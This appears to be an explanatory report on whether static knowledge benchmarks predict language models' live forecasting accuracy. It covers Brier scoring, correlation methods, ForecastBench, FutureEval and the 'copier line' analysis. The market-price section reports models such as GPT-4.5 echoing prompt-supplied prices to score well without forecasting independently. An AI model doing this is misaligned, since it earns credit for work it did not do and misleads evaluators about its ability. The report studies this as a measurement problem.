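# Do knowledge benchmarks predict live forecasting skill in language models?

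## Knowledge tests, live forecasts and how to compare them

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learns from a vast body of text to predict the next word. Developers and outside testers grade these models mostly on static benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Many of the best-known are knowledge benchmarks, made up of factual or academic questions. MMLU covers school and professional subjects, GPQA covers graduate-level science, and Humanity's Last Exam contains very hard questions from specialists in many fields. A smaller group of researchers runs live forecasting tests, in which they ask a model for probabilities about events whose outcomes nobody knows yet and score its answers once the outcomes are known.

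A tester can score a new model on a static benchmark almost at once. Live forecasting questions take weeks or months to resolve (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026), and by then the developer may well have replaced the model. *ForecastBench-Sim*, the forecasting test introduced in that paper, uses simulated worlds partly to avoid this wait. People choosing a model for forecasting would therefore like to predict its skill from its benchmark scores. People who forecast AI progress have a similar interest, since they often extrapolate static benchmark trends to infer what future models will be able to do.

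Language models have become good at forecasting, though this is a separate matter from whether that inference works. The Forecasting Research Institute titled its July 2026 results *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Superforecasters are people with a record of top accuracy in forecasting tournaments. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) found that human experts selected by the forecasting platform Metaculus were ahead of a team of the ten best bots, but the difference was not statistically significant.

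### One exam question and one live question

An MMLU-style question might be "Which enzyme unwinds the DNA double helix before a cell copies it?", with four answer choices. The answer is helicase, and future events won't change it. A model that has learned from a biology textbook will probably pick it, and the grader only has to check one letter.

One live question in *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the Forecasting Research Institute's live test, is whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% over this month's value by a given date, according to ACLED, a database of political conflict. Some stored knowledge helps, such as knowledge of Niger's politics and of what ACLED counts as a protest. But this month's count almost certainly falls after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data holds little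 or nothing, so the model has to get the count from the prompt or from a search.

The forecast also depends on the base rate, meaning how often such a rise happens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Niger averages about eight protests a month and that the monthly counts vary randomly around that average (a Poisson distribution). After a typical month of 8, a 10% rise means 9 or more, which happens about 41% of the time. After an unusually busy month of 14, it means 16 or more, and the chance drops below 1%. After a quiet month of 4, a count of 5 is enough, and the chance is 90%. A model that knows a great deal about Niger could get all three cases badly wrong if it based its forecasts only on the politics.

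The question's wording also matters. ACLED's count determines the answer, even if newspapers report a different one, and Karger and colleagues use the latest version of the data, which ACLED may have revised in the meantime. Finally, the model has to turn all this into a probability, and 60% and 90% receive different scores even though both mean "probably yes".

Static benchmarks also involve each of these demands to some degree. Careful reading helps on an exam, and a model can learn many base rates from its training text. So performance on the two kinds of test should be related, and the interesting question is how strongly.

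### Scoring a probability

The usual yardstick for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability *f* and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecaster who says 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Always answering 50% earns 0.25 whatever happens, so a forecaster who cannot beat 0.25 has added nothing. (For questions about quantities there is a relative, the continuous ranked probability score or CRPS, which grades a whole probability distribution.)

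Karger and colleagues chose the Brier score partly because it is strictly proper, which means that forecasters do best, on average, by reporting exactly what they believe. A line of algebra shows why. If the event has a true probability *q* and the forecaster says *f*, the expected score is

q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f² = q(1 − q) + (f − q)²

The term q(1 − q) comes from chance, and no choice of *f* can reduce it. The term (f − q)² is the penalty for missing the true probability, and it is zero only when *f* equals *q*.

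Two hypothetical models, A and B, hold the same facts. Both sort the same 100 questions identically, rating 50 events as likely and 50 as unlikely. Of the likely events, 35 happen, and of the unlikely ones, 15 do. Model A assigns a probability of 70% to each likely event and 30% to each unlikely one, while Model B assigns 95% and 5%.

| | Forecasts given | Right, if marked true/false | Brier score |
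|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% and 30% | 70 of 100 | 0.21 |
| Model B | 95% and 5% | 70 of 100 | 0.27 |
| Always 50% | 50% | none to mark | 0.25 |

A and B would get the same marks on a true-or-false test. On the Brier score, B does worse than a forecaster who answers 50% to everything, even though B can tell likely events from unlikely ones. The entire gap between A and B comes from the penalty term, (0.95 − 0.70)² = 0.0625.

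Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so that events given 70% happen about 70% of the time. In the example, A is calibrated and B is not. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. Lee and colleagues measure it as the correlation between a model's forecasts and the true probabilities, which they estimate by replaying each simulated world many times. In the example, the correlation between forecast and outcome is 0.4 for both A and B. The constant 50% forecaster is perfectly calibrated, since 50 of the 100 events happened, but has no discrimination.

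Multiple-choice exams reward something close to discrimination, and calibration hardly affects their scores. This is a reason to expect exam scores to predict the discrimination part of forecasting skill but not the calibration part.

### Comparing two rankings of models

When two tests have scored the same set of models, researchers usually compare them by rank correlation, also called Spearman's ρ. They rank the models on each test and ask how far the two orders agree: +1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones, −1 for exactly reversed ones. Without ties,

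ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the gap between a model's two ranks. With five models and two pairs of neighbours swapped, Σd² is 4 and ρ is 0.8. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress and keeps a large collection of benchmark results, uses ranks because scores rise unevenly and then flatten as models near the top of a test, so two benchmarks seldom relate in a straight line.

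Rank correlation is simple, but it depends heavily on which models are in the sample, because models released years apart differ on almost every test. Suppose a sample has four models from 2023 and four from 2026, and every newer model beats every older one on two tests. Even if the two tests put the models within each group in unrelated orders, the expected rank correlation is 0.76. The results Epoch reports for METR Time Horizons, which measures the length of tasks a model can complete, run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and a test that covers such a wide range of models will agree with almost any other test that covers a similar range.

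A narrow sample instead makes the correlation too low. In the imaginary case, dropping the four older models takes the expected correlation from 0.76 to zero. A real relation also looks weaker. If two tests correlate at 0.8 over a wide range of models, and a researcher keeps only a group whose scores on one test are spread a quarter as widely, the correlation falls to about 0.32 (assuming a straight-line relation with even scatter). Lee and colleagues saw a smaller drop. Their combined score for forecasts about simulated worlds correlated at 0.86 with Epoch's index of general capability over 24 models, but at 0.79 over the 17 of those that also had ForecastBench scores, a group that excluded six of the eight strongest models.

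The wide and narrow figures are both valid, but they suit different purposes. The wide figure shows whether the tests agree across generations, which matters for extending a trend over five years. Somebody choosing among this month's leading models needs the narrow figure, which is nearly always lower.

Noise also sets a ceiling. The reliability of a test is the correlation it would have with itself if the testers reran it on fresh questions of the same kind. A classical formula from mental testing relates the correlation that researchers observe to the one that error-free tests would show:

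observed r = true r × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

If a static benchmark has a reliability of 0.9 and a live test has a reliability of 0.6, the square root of their product is about 0.73. Even if the two tests measured exactly the same ability, their scores would correlate, on average, at no more than about 0.73. An observed correlation of 0.6 would then suggest a true correlation of about 0.8. The formula assumes that the errors on the two tests are unrelated, and it applies only roughly to rank correlations. Any error in the reliability figures also carries over into the corrected correlation.

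Live tests tend to have low reliability because each question resolves only once. Say an event has a true chance of 70%, and one model says 70% while another says 60%. The better forecaster's expected advantage in squared error is 0.1² = 0.01 per question. But three times in ten the event doesn't happen, and the worse forecaster wins that question by 0.13. The better forecaster's expected lead reaches two standard errors only after about 340 such questions, all independent. Real questions are often related (one election can settle a dozen of them), so more are needed in practice.

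Forecasting tests can be less noisy in simulated worlds, where the tester controls the outcome. Lee and colleagues scored forecasts against 1,000 replays of each situation, split their worlds into two halves and ranked the models on each half. Agreement between the two rankings averaged 0.94 for all the simulations together, and was 0.85 for the strategy game alone and 0.86 for the epidemic model alone. Yet some models moved by as many as 13 places out of 24 when the researchers changed the prompt for one set of questions. A reliability figure therefore applies only to the things the testers varied, and one based on new questions under a single prompt may overstate how reliable the test is.

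### What static benchmarks share

Models that rank high on one static benchmark tend to rank high on others. Epoch compared 17 benchmarks (15 by another count on the same page), with at least five models in common for every pair, and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. It sorted the benchmarks by hand into maths, coding, reasoning and other. The median was 0.79 within categories and 0.68 across them, so a model's rank on a coding test predicts its rank in maths nearly as well as another maths test would. Epoch warns that the samples are small and that wide time spans raise some of the correlations.

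This agreement is the case for the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, which compresses many benchmarks into one scale of general capability. Most comparisons between static scores and forecasting use the ECI or something like it, so its construction matters. The method, item response theory, comes from educational testing, where it serves to compare pupils who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the core equation:

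expected score of model m on benchmark b = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b (C_m − D_b)))

C_m is the model's capability, which is the ECI. D_b is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and α_b is its slope, which sets how fast the expected score rises with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50%. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a steeper slope. Going from 20% to 80% takes a gain of about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML.

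A computer fits all three sets of numbers at once from the published scores, using models tested on several benchmarks to link the benchmarks together. In Epoch AI's data, the original GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and 1% on a mock version of the AIME, an American high-school competition. GPT-5 scored 87% on the mock AIME and 25% on FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. Because both models took the mock AIME, GPT-4 and FrontierMath can be placed on one scale without testing GPT-4 on FrontierMath, which would be far too hard for it. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index now draws on 41 benchmarks. A model gets an ECI only if it has at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% carry little information. Every ECI comes with a 90% interval. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch set the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet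 at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The ECI includes coding and agentic tasks, in which a model operates software over many steps, so a high value does not necessarily mean that a model knows a lot of facts. Knowledge tests are still central to the index. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis, which looks for the weighted sums of scores that account for the most variation, and found one component covering about half the variance. GPQA's hardest subset had the largest weight in that component. Developers can also tune a model for particular benchmarks, which Epoch AI concedes would make the index overstate the model's capability.

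The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes a more basic objection. It compares the ECI to IQ and argues that the index measures a tendency to score well on benchmarks, and that the size of a ten-point step depends on modelling assumptions. This is a serious problem for trend lines drawn through ECI values, but a smaller one for rank correlations, which use only the order of the models.

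Comparisons that use a pure knowledge test are much rarer. One appears in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026), where models predicted the results of longitudinal studies, which follow the same subjects over time. The models' error correlated at −0.36 with their score on MMLU-Pro, a harder descendant of MMLU, so more knowledgeable models tended to err less. The strongest single correlation was with calibration, at −0.43, and the correlation with a coding test was only −0.10. General benchmark performance taken together accounted for 60% of the variation in error, whereas a correlation of −0.36 corresponds to about 13%. Averaging many tests reduces noise, which would widen that gap by itself, so the figures do not prove that knowledge matters little. The studies were also not live events, but the result suggests that a correlation with a composite index is not necessarily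 a correlation with knowledge.

### Two meanings of "separable"

People who ask whether forecasting is a separate capability may be asking whether some models consistently forecast better than others after allowing for general capability, or whether somebody can change a model's forecasting skill without changing what it knows. The first question is statistical and the second is causal.

The statistical version calls for a partial correlation, the correlation between two scores after removing what each shares with a third. Writing k for knowledge, f for forecasting and g for general capability,

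partial r = (r_kf − r_kg × r_fg) / √((1 − r_kg²)(1 − r_fg²))

Lee and colleagues tested knowledge of a narrow subject, the inner workings of Micropolis, the open-source version of the city-building game SimCity. They asked 24 models to mark each of 206 statements about the game true, false or unknown, and had the same models forecast what would happen in simulated Micropolis cities. On events of middling probability, knowledge and forecasting accuracy correlated at 0.81. The ECI correlated at 0.69 with the knowledge score and at 0.80 with forecasting accuracy, and adjusting for it with the formula lowers the correlation between knowledge and forecasting to 0.59. So on these events, models that knew more about the game tended to forecast better than their general capability would suggest. For rare events, the correlation fell from 0.58 to 0.12 after the same adjustment. The knowledge score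 is a rough measure because it also depends on how willing a model is to guess, and one model answered "unknown" to 98% of the statements.

Partial correlation can also test whether models have forecasting skill beyond the general capability measured by the ECI. If they do, scores on two unrelated forecasting tests should still correlate after controlling for the ECI. Lee and colleagues compared their simulated-world score with three outside forecasting benchmarks and got partial correlations of 0.59 with Metaculus's FutureEval, 0.67 with Prophet Arena, which uses prediction-market questions, and −0.25 with ForecastBench. All three 95% intervals include zero, and the one for Prophet Arena, with only nine models, runs from −0.47 to 1.00, so these data cannot settle the question. Noise can also mislead in either direction. An imprecise ECI leaves some general capability in the remainder, which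 then looks like special skill, while noisy forecasting scores can hide a special skill that exists.

The causal version of the question needs an experiment. The simplest is to replace every 95% that Model B gives in the worked example with 70%, and every 5% with 30%. This lowers its Brier score from 0.27 to 0.21 without teaching it any new facts or changing its exam score. Calibration, at least, can therefore in principle improve without added knowledge. Whether discrimination can also be taught without adding knowledge is harder to say without an experiment.

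Forecasting could be statistically inseparable from other abilities and still be trainable on its own. Epoch's essay on "Claudiness" describes two worlds that would produce much the same benchmark data. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on all tasks, so a developer who raises it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers improve them all at once because customers want all of them. Forecasting scores could then rise in step with other scores even though a developer could train forecasting alone. The essay found a hint of the contingent world in a weak second component of the data, on which Anthropic's Claude models stood out for agentic tasks and lagged in maths and vision. Researchers also disagree about the number of components. The *ADELE technical blog* cites one 2023 study that found three underlying factors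 in language models' scores and another that found only one.

Epoch's essay proposes to tell the worlds apart by checking whether scores follow general capability on a benchmark that measures something unusual and cannot have leaked into training data. Live forecasting meets the leakage condition better than almost any other test, since the answers do not exist when the models respond. It is less clear whether live forecasting is unusual enough, because outsiders do not know what the developers trained on.

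## ForecastBench: general test scores and accuracy on unanswered questions

The Forecasting Research Institute has run ForecastBench since 2024. Researchers have compared its results with three other measures of models: ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer; training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model; and the ECI, a composite of many kinds of static benchmarks. None of the three is a knowledge benchmark, so the comparisons show whether generally stronger models forecast better but give only indirect evidence about factual knowledge.

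### How a forecasting round works

Every night a program collects questions for ForecastBench from nine sources. The question bank held 6,435 questions when Karger and colleagues described it. About a third were market questions, from the prediction markets Manifold and Polymarket and the forecasting platforms Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. One Manifold question is whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. The rest are dataset questions, which the program writes by filling in templates with data from public databases of armed conflict, economic statistics, share prices, weather and Wikipedia tables. One from September 2025 was whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold the 400 m individual medley world record a month later.

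Every two weeks the program draws a set of questions for the models. In 2024 a set had 1,000 questions. Half of them were combination questions, which pair two ordinary questions and ask for the probability that both events happen, only one does, or neither does. The 2025 rounds were smaller, with 250 market and 250 dataset questions (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, *How well can large language models predict the future?*). Developers receive the questions 24 hours before the deadline, which leaves little time to work through them by hand. A model gives one probability for a market question and up to eight for a dataset question, each for a different date from a week to ten years ahead.

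Dataset questions resolve on schedule, but a market question can stay open for years. Karger and colleagues gave each open market question a provisional score, the squared distance between the forecast and the platform's latest crowd forecast, and replaced it once the outcome was known. So an early market score partly measures agreement with the crowd. The overall score is the plain average of the dataset score and the market score, however few market questions there are. Good Judgment, in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, noted in April 2026 that only a fraction of the questions had resolved, and that these leaned towards dataset questions and the shortest horizons. (Good Judgment sells superforecasting services, so it has a stake in how the comparison with humans turns out.)

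### The 2024 comparison with people

Karger and colleagues tested 17 models and two groups of people in a forecasting round due on 21 July 2024. The people answered a random sample of 200 of the ordinary questions. In the first group, 500 members of the public each spent an hour on 20 questions. The second group, 39 superforecasters, had nine days. Each began with 20 questions alone, and about halfway through they could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The median forecast was used to represent each group.

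Some prompts asked the models only for a probability, while a "scratchpad" prompt led them through reasons for and against. Either kind could include the current market price, and some scratchpad prompts added news articles. The table gives some of the Brier scores on the 200 questions (lower is better). All three Claude entries used the scratchpad prompt without news.

| Forecaster | Saw the market price? | Dataset questions | Market questions | Overall |
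|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | yes | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| General public | yes | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.121 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | yes | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.122 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | no | 0.138 | 0.133 | 0.136 |
| Claude 2.1 | yes | 0.217 | 0.095 | 0.156 |

The superforecasters beat the best model entry, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with market prices (p < 0.001). Models had already passed human performance on many static benchmarks, but here the best of them only matched the median of a group of people who mostly had no forecasting experience. Adding recent news to the prompt did not help. Models did even worse on combination questions. With these included, GPT-4o was the best model and scored 0.130, against 0.076 for the superforecasters. Karger and colleagues probably understated human accuracy on these questions, because they multiplied the humans' separate probabilities as if the two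 events were unrelated.

Changing the prompt moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by about as much as the gap between the best model and the superforecasters. It scored 0.122 with the scratchpad and market prices, and 0.150 with a bare request and no prices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet therefore had no single forecasting score, whereas a model has one score, or nearly one, on a typical static benchmark.

The Forecasting Research Institute still uses these 2024 forecasts as its human baseline, and its July 2026 finding of parity with superforecasters depends on them. Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that the forecasts show superforecasters working largely alone with little updating. That is somewhat unfair to the 2024 study, which included a group stage, but the humans did forecast only once, and the models have kept improving. The Institute has announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026.

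### Scoring forecasters who answered different questions

A plain Brier score works when everybody answers the same questions. It breaks down when one model forecasts in a quiet month and another in the month of a close election. In 2025 the Institute therefore introduced a difficulty-adjusted Brier score:

adjusted score = Brier score − difficulty of the question

For market questions on the main leaderboard, a question's difficulty is the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due. The adjusted score is the forecaster's squared error minus this difficulty, so lower is better. If the price was 40% and the event happened, the market's error is 0.36. A forecaster who said 50% has an error of 0.25 and an adjusted score of −0.11, better than the market. If the price was 97% and the event happened, a forecaster who said 90% has an error of only 0.01, but an adjusted score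 of about +0.009, slightly worse than the market.

For dataset questions, which have no market price, the Institute fits a two-way fixed effects model. The model treats each raw score as the sum of a number for the forecaster, a number for the question and some chance variation. The Institute estimates all the numbers together, using forecasters who answered several rounds to link the rounds. This allows comparisons between forecasters who never answered the same question, though less reliably. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, shares no questions with the superforecasters of July 2024, so Bastani and colleagues describe their relative standing as an extrapolation through the models in between.

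The Institute tested the method on simulated forecasters whose true skill it knew. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an outside analysis of the benchmark, reports that the adjusted scores produced a ranking that correlated at 0.91 with the true one. The correlation for plain Brier scores was only 0.64, so correlating raw scores from different rounds with a static benchmark adds a good deal of noise.

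There are two main leaderboards. The baseline leaderboard is for models as they come, with no tools, no fine-tuning, no scaffold and no market prices. On the tournament leaderboard teams may use anything, and the Institute's own prompts for it include the market price. Models join the leaderboards 50 days after their first forecasts, because the Institute found that it needs about that long to estimate accuracy reliably. (A preliminary board ranks new entries sooner, on dataset questions alone.)

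Since March 2026 the leaderboards have shown the Brier Index, which *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds) defines as (1 − √Brier score) × 100. Higher is better: always answering 50% scores 50, and perfect foresight scores 100.

### How forecasting accuracy correlates with general ability

The published correlations are all similar in size. The table shows them with the sign set so that a positive number means stronger models forecast better.

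| General measure | Forecasting score | Models | Correlation | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena rating | 2024 overall Brier score | 16 or 17 | 0.68 (p = 0.003) | Karger and colleagues |
| Training compute | 2024 overall Brier score | 9 or 10 | 0.67 (p = 0.046) | Karger and colleagues |
| ECI | Dataset questions, baseline leaderboard | 23 | 0.68 | Lee and colleagues, June 2026 |
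| ECI | Overall score | 17 | 0.62 (0.18 to 0.88) | Lee and colleagues, November 2026 |

Karger and colleagues don't report sample sizes for their two Pearson correlations, so the sizes in the table are inferred from the reported p-values. The compute correlation is therefore based on about ten models, and it is only just statistically significant. On the fitted line, a tenfold increase in training compute is associated with a Brier score about 0.028 lower, roughly the gap between the best model and the superforecasters that year.

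The two ECI figures come from successive versions of the ForecastBench-Sim paper. The June version uses scores on dataset questions only, from "zero-shot" entries, in which the model gets a simple request and no worked procedure. The November version uses the overall score, which includes market questions, and a mostly newer set of models.

All four correlations are well below 1, but part of the shortfall must be noise. Dominus reports that in the Institute's own stability analysis, market rankings settle at a correlation of about 0.8 to 0.9 after 50 days. The simulation result is similar, since a correlation of 0.91 with true skill corresponds to a reliability of 0.91², or 0.83. If the ECI has a reliability of 0.95 (an assumption, but a broad composite ought to be steady), then it and ForecastBench would correlate at about 0.87 to 0.92 even if they measured exactly the same ability. The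 observed correlation of 0.68 therefore suggests a true correlation of roughly 0.74 to 0.78, which means the two share a bit more than half of their variation.

This correction is rough because the stability figures describe market questions, while the 0.68 comes from dataset questions. If reliability on dataset questions were only 0.6, the corrected correlation would be about 0.9. Sampling error is a larger source of uncertainty. With 23 models, the 95% interval around 0.68 runs from about 0.37 to 0.85, so the data are consistent with a fairly weak connection between forecasting and general capability, and nearly consistent with the two being the same thing.

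### Are newer models simply better at everything?

The 30 models that Lee and colleagues matched to ForecastBench in June range from GPT-3.5 Turbo, first released in 2023, to Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025. That span is wide enough to raise the correlation by itself. How much of the 0.68 correlation between the ECI and forecasting accuracy it explains depends on how well release date alone predicts forecasting accuracy. In a hypothetical case where release date correlates at 0.8 with the ECI and 0.6 with forecasting accuracy, holding the date constant lowers the correlation from 0.68 to 0.42. If release date correlates at only 0.4 with forecasting accuracy, the correlation falls only to 0.65. Release dates could therefore account for a large share of the correlation or for very little.

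The November sample is more informative here because its 17 models are closer together in time. The oldest, DeepSeek V3, is from the end of 2024, and the newest are from 2026. The sample also mixes large and small models of the same age. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5 and the much smaller GPT-5 Nano on the same day, and their ECI values are 150.0 and 140.8. Capability is therefore less tied to release date in this sample, but the correlation is still 0.62. It would probably have fallen further if the 2023 to 2025 figure had come mainly from the passage of time. The comparison is imperfect because the forecasting scores also differ.

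The sample has only 17 models, and removing three of them (Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3 235B and GPT-5.4 Nano) raises the correlation from 0.62 to 0.73. The overall scores of all 17 lie between 54.6 and 61.1 on the Brier Index, so many models ranked next to each other differ only slightly.

Partial correlation can also test whether ForecastBench and FutureEval, another live test, share a forecasting skill that the ECI doesn't capture. Across the 14 models that both tests cover, ForecastBench correlates at 0.77 with FutureEval and 0.73 with the ECI, and FutureEval correlates at 0.80 with the ECI. These figures imply a partial correlation of about 0.45 between the two live tests after controlling for the ECI. That would be a moderate shared skill, but with 14 models the confidence interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.8, so there may be none.

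ForecastBench also differs from the other live tests. Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.86 between FutureEval and Prophet Arena, but only 0.60 between ForecastBench and Prophet Arena. One possible reason is that half of the ForecastBench score comes from automatically written dataset questions, which have no counterpart in a benchmark made up of prediction-market questions. Another is that the models see different information in their prompts.

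### Copying the market price

In October 2025, the best model on the tournament leaderboard was GPT-4.5, with an adjusted Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters. This was odd because GPT-4.5 was eight months old and the leaderboard included several newer models. OpenAI's o3 was ahead on dataset questions, but GPT-4.5 led overall because of its results on market questions.

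Bastani and colleagues found the reason by comparing GPT-4.5's forecasts with the market prices in its prompts, which correlated at 0.994. GPT-4.5 submitted the exact market price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median distance from the price was half a percentage point. Other models did much the same. Prediction markets are accurate, so a model that repeats the price gets a good score without making its own forecast.

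The 2024 scores already showed some sign of this. With the price in the prompt, Claude 2.1, released in 2023, did better on market questions than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.095 against 0.107). It did far worse on dataset questions, which have no market price (0.217 against 0.138). There were only 76 market questions, so the reversal could be luck, but it is the pattern one would expect if the weaker model stuck to the price and the stronger one moved away from it.

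This distorts any comparison with static benchmarks, because copying a number takes almost no ability. Weak and strong models that copy will get nearly the same market score, and a strong model that tries to reason for itself may get a worse one. The correlation with general capability then falls for reasons that have little to do with whether capable models forecast well. Market questions make up half of the overall score, so the problem affects that score too.

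The market price in the prompt is usually ten days old by the deadline, so a model with web access could do better by looking up the current price than by copying the old one. Bastani and colleagues worry that capable models may start finding prediction markets without being asked. Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* backtest on US interest-rate decisions in which an AI system matched the market and wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers".

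### The copier line

Dominus analyzed 423,396 resolved market forecasts to examine what a market score measures when the prompt includes the market price. The scoring rule defines a market question's difficulty as the market's own error, so an entry that submits the market's price on the due date gets an adjusted score of exactly zero. The adjusted score therefore measures how much a forecaster improves on the market price.

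The leaderboard doesn't show that zero. It adds a constant, the average difficulty of all the market questions, and then converts the result to the Brier Index. On 11 August 2026 the constant was 0.0769. The superforecasters' adjusted score was −0.0173, so their index was

(1 − √(0.0769 − 0.0173)) × 100 ≈ 75.6

An entry that submitted the due-date price would have scored 72.3. Entrants' prompts contained only the ten-day-old price, which is slightly less accurate, with a Brier score of 0.084 versus 0.077. Copying that price unchanged would score 70.9, which Dominus calls the copier line. Of the 273 leaderboard entries, 204 were at or below it.

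In a stricter test, Dominus took each of 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions and resampled the questions 2,000 times to see whether the entry was reliably better or worse than the due-date price. After correction for the number of tests, 442 entries were significantly worse and none was significantly better. The superforecasters and an AI system from the company Cassi came closest to beating the price, and both were significantly better without the correction (p = 0.017 and 0.004). Dominus argues that these two don't need the correction because other people had singled them out before the analysis. That seems reasonable, though the Institute had singled out Cassi because of its high score on much the same data.

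The Institute gives its own models the same questions twice, once with the market price in the prompt and once without. Across 30 such paired runs, including the price raised scores on market questions by a median of 15.7 index points. Without the price, the models typically scored 51.5, barely above the 50 earned by always answering 50%. With it, they typically scored 68.1, still below the score for copying the price exactly, so on average their changes to the market's forecast made it slightly worse.

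Market questions make up half of the overall score, so a gain of 15.7 points on them adds almost 8 points overall. The best and worst of the 17 models in the November comparison with the ECI are 6.5 points apart. Including a price in the prompt can therefore affect the score more than the choice among those models.

Dominus notes that the analysis can't establish why a forecast is close to the market price. The forecaster may have copied the price, looked up a newer one, or used good independent judgement that agrees with the market. The human forecasters saw the price too, and one superforecaster wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." The difficulty adjustment is also flawed. When the market does badly on a question, the average forecaster does badly too, but only by about two-thirds as much, so a forecaster who happens to get more of those questions looks better.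 This effect was tiny for the superforecasters (0.0006).

The Institute told Dominus that it scores the two leaderboards differently because tournament entrants have tools and scaffolds and baseline models do not. It considers the market price on the due date a fair reference for tournament entrants. For baseline models, it estimates the difficulty of market questions from the forecasters' scores, as it does for dataset questions. It also said that it plans to retire the baseline leaderboard. The Institute had already published most of the underlying facts, including the advantage of seeing the price. It had also explained that it makes the adjustment because a forecaster should rank above the market only by beating it. Dominus accepts this and objects mainly to how other people repeat the headline scores.

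Good Judgment complains that the Institute's July 2026 post on parity did not mention copying, and that nobody had checked whether the top systems were forecasting or just collecting prices. It also disputes the Institute's view that market questions test judgement about novel events, arguing that some, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, can be answered by looking up a sports database. The comparison with the copier line partly resolves the complaint about copying. Cassi's system scored 5.7 index points better than its prompt price would have, so it was not just repeating that price, though it could still have been using more recent prices.

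### Which leaderboard to set beside a static benchmark

The baseline leaderboard is the fairer choice for a comparison with static benchmarks. It holds the prompt nearly constant and leaves out tools and market prices, so differences in the scores come mostly from the models. Bastani and colleagues similarly say that, for market questions, the baseline leaderboard "tells the real story". They found that progress on those questions was more than twice as fast when models had no prices to copy.

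The tournament leaderboard is better for measuring how accurate a forecasting system people can build. Its entries include teams' own pipelines, which combine searches, sub-questions and several models, so one model's static score can't be expected to predict the whole pipeline's accuracy.

Market questions are poorly suited to this comparison, even on the baseline leaderboard. A model without news or prices has to forecast from training data that may be a year old, and a median of 51.5 leaves little room for real differences in skill. Scores probably also depend on the model's knowledge cutoff. Newer models tend to have later cutoffs, which would reintroduce the time-span effect.

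The baseline dataset questions mostly avoid this problem. The prompt gives the current value of the series, such as the latest inflation figure, but the question is usually whether the value will rise, so the model has nothing to copy. The June correlation of 0.68 with the ECI is based on scores from these questions, so it is the most useful published figure for this purpose. But the test is narrow. The Institute thinks language models may have an advantage over people on dataset questions because the work is largely looking up data and establishing base rates, and the correlation may not hold for questions about elections or wars.

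Anyone repeating the comparison should also take all the scores from the same day. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' published market index fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although their forecasts had not changed, because the average difficulty in the formula had risen by 37%. Scores from a single day keep their order, but if a sample mixed scores from April and August, some models' ranks would depend on when their scores were downloaded. Once the baseline leaderboard is gone, researchers may have to run the bare models themselves while each round's questions are still open.

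## Metaculus tournaments: many models, one prompt

On ForecastBench, models either forecast without any news or receive a market price that they can copy. Metaculus runs a live test that mostly avoids both problems. It enters dozens of its own bots, which forecast without human help and are nearly identical except for the language model they use. It gives most of them recent news and hides its best human forecasters' answers from every bot. Metaculus began the series in 2024 as AI Benchmarking and now calls it FutureEval.

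### How a season works

In Spring 2026, Metaculus released a new question every two hours, day and night, and closed each one after 90 minutes. Just over half of the questions had yes-or-no answers, about a third had numeric answers, and the rest were multiple choice. One asked for the average US petrol price in April 2026, which came to $4.103 a gallon, and another asked where March 2026 would rank among the warmest Marches on record. Outside developers entered 111 bots and competed for $50,000, and Metaculus ran 65 more that could not win prizes. Metaculus annulled 30 questions, leaving 297 that counted.

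Ten Pro forecasters, whom Metaculus picks for their records on its platform, answered 99 of those questions, chosen at random. They had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots answered in the last 90 minutes of the three days, so both sides could know about the same news, and neither could see the other's forecasts. To form a bot team, Metaculus ranks the bots on the questions that the Pros did not answer and takes the top ten, so a bot can't get onto the team through luck on the shared questions. The team's answer to a yes-or-no question is the median of its members' probabilities.

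Copying hasn't vanished altogether, because a bot can still look up a similar question on a prediction market, and some developers build that in.

### The head-to-head score

Metaculus compares two forecasters by the probabilities, p_A and p_B, that they gave to what actually happened:

head-to-head score of A against B = 100 × ln(p_A / p_B)

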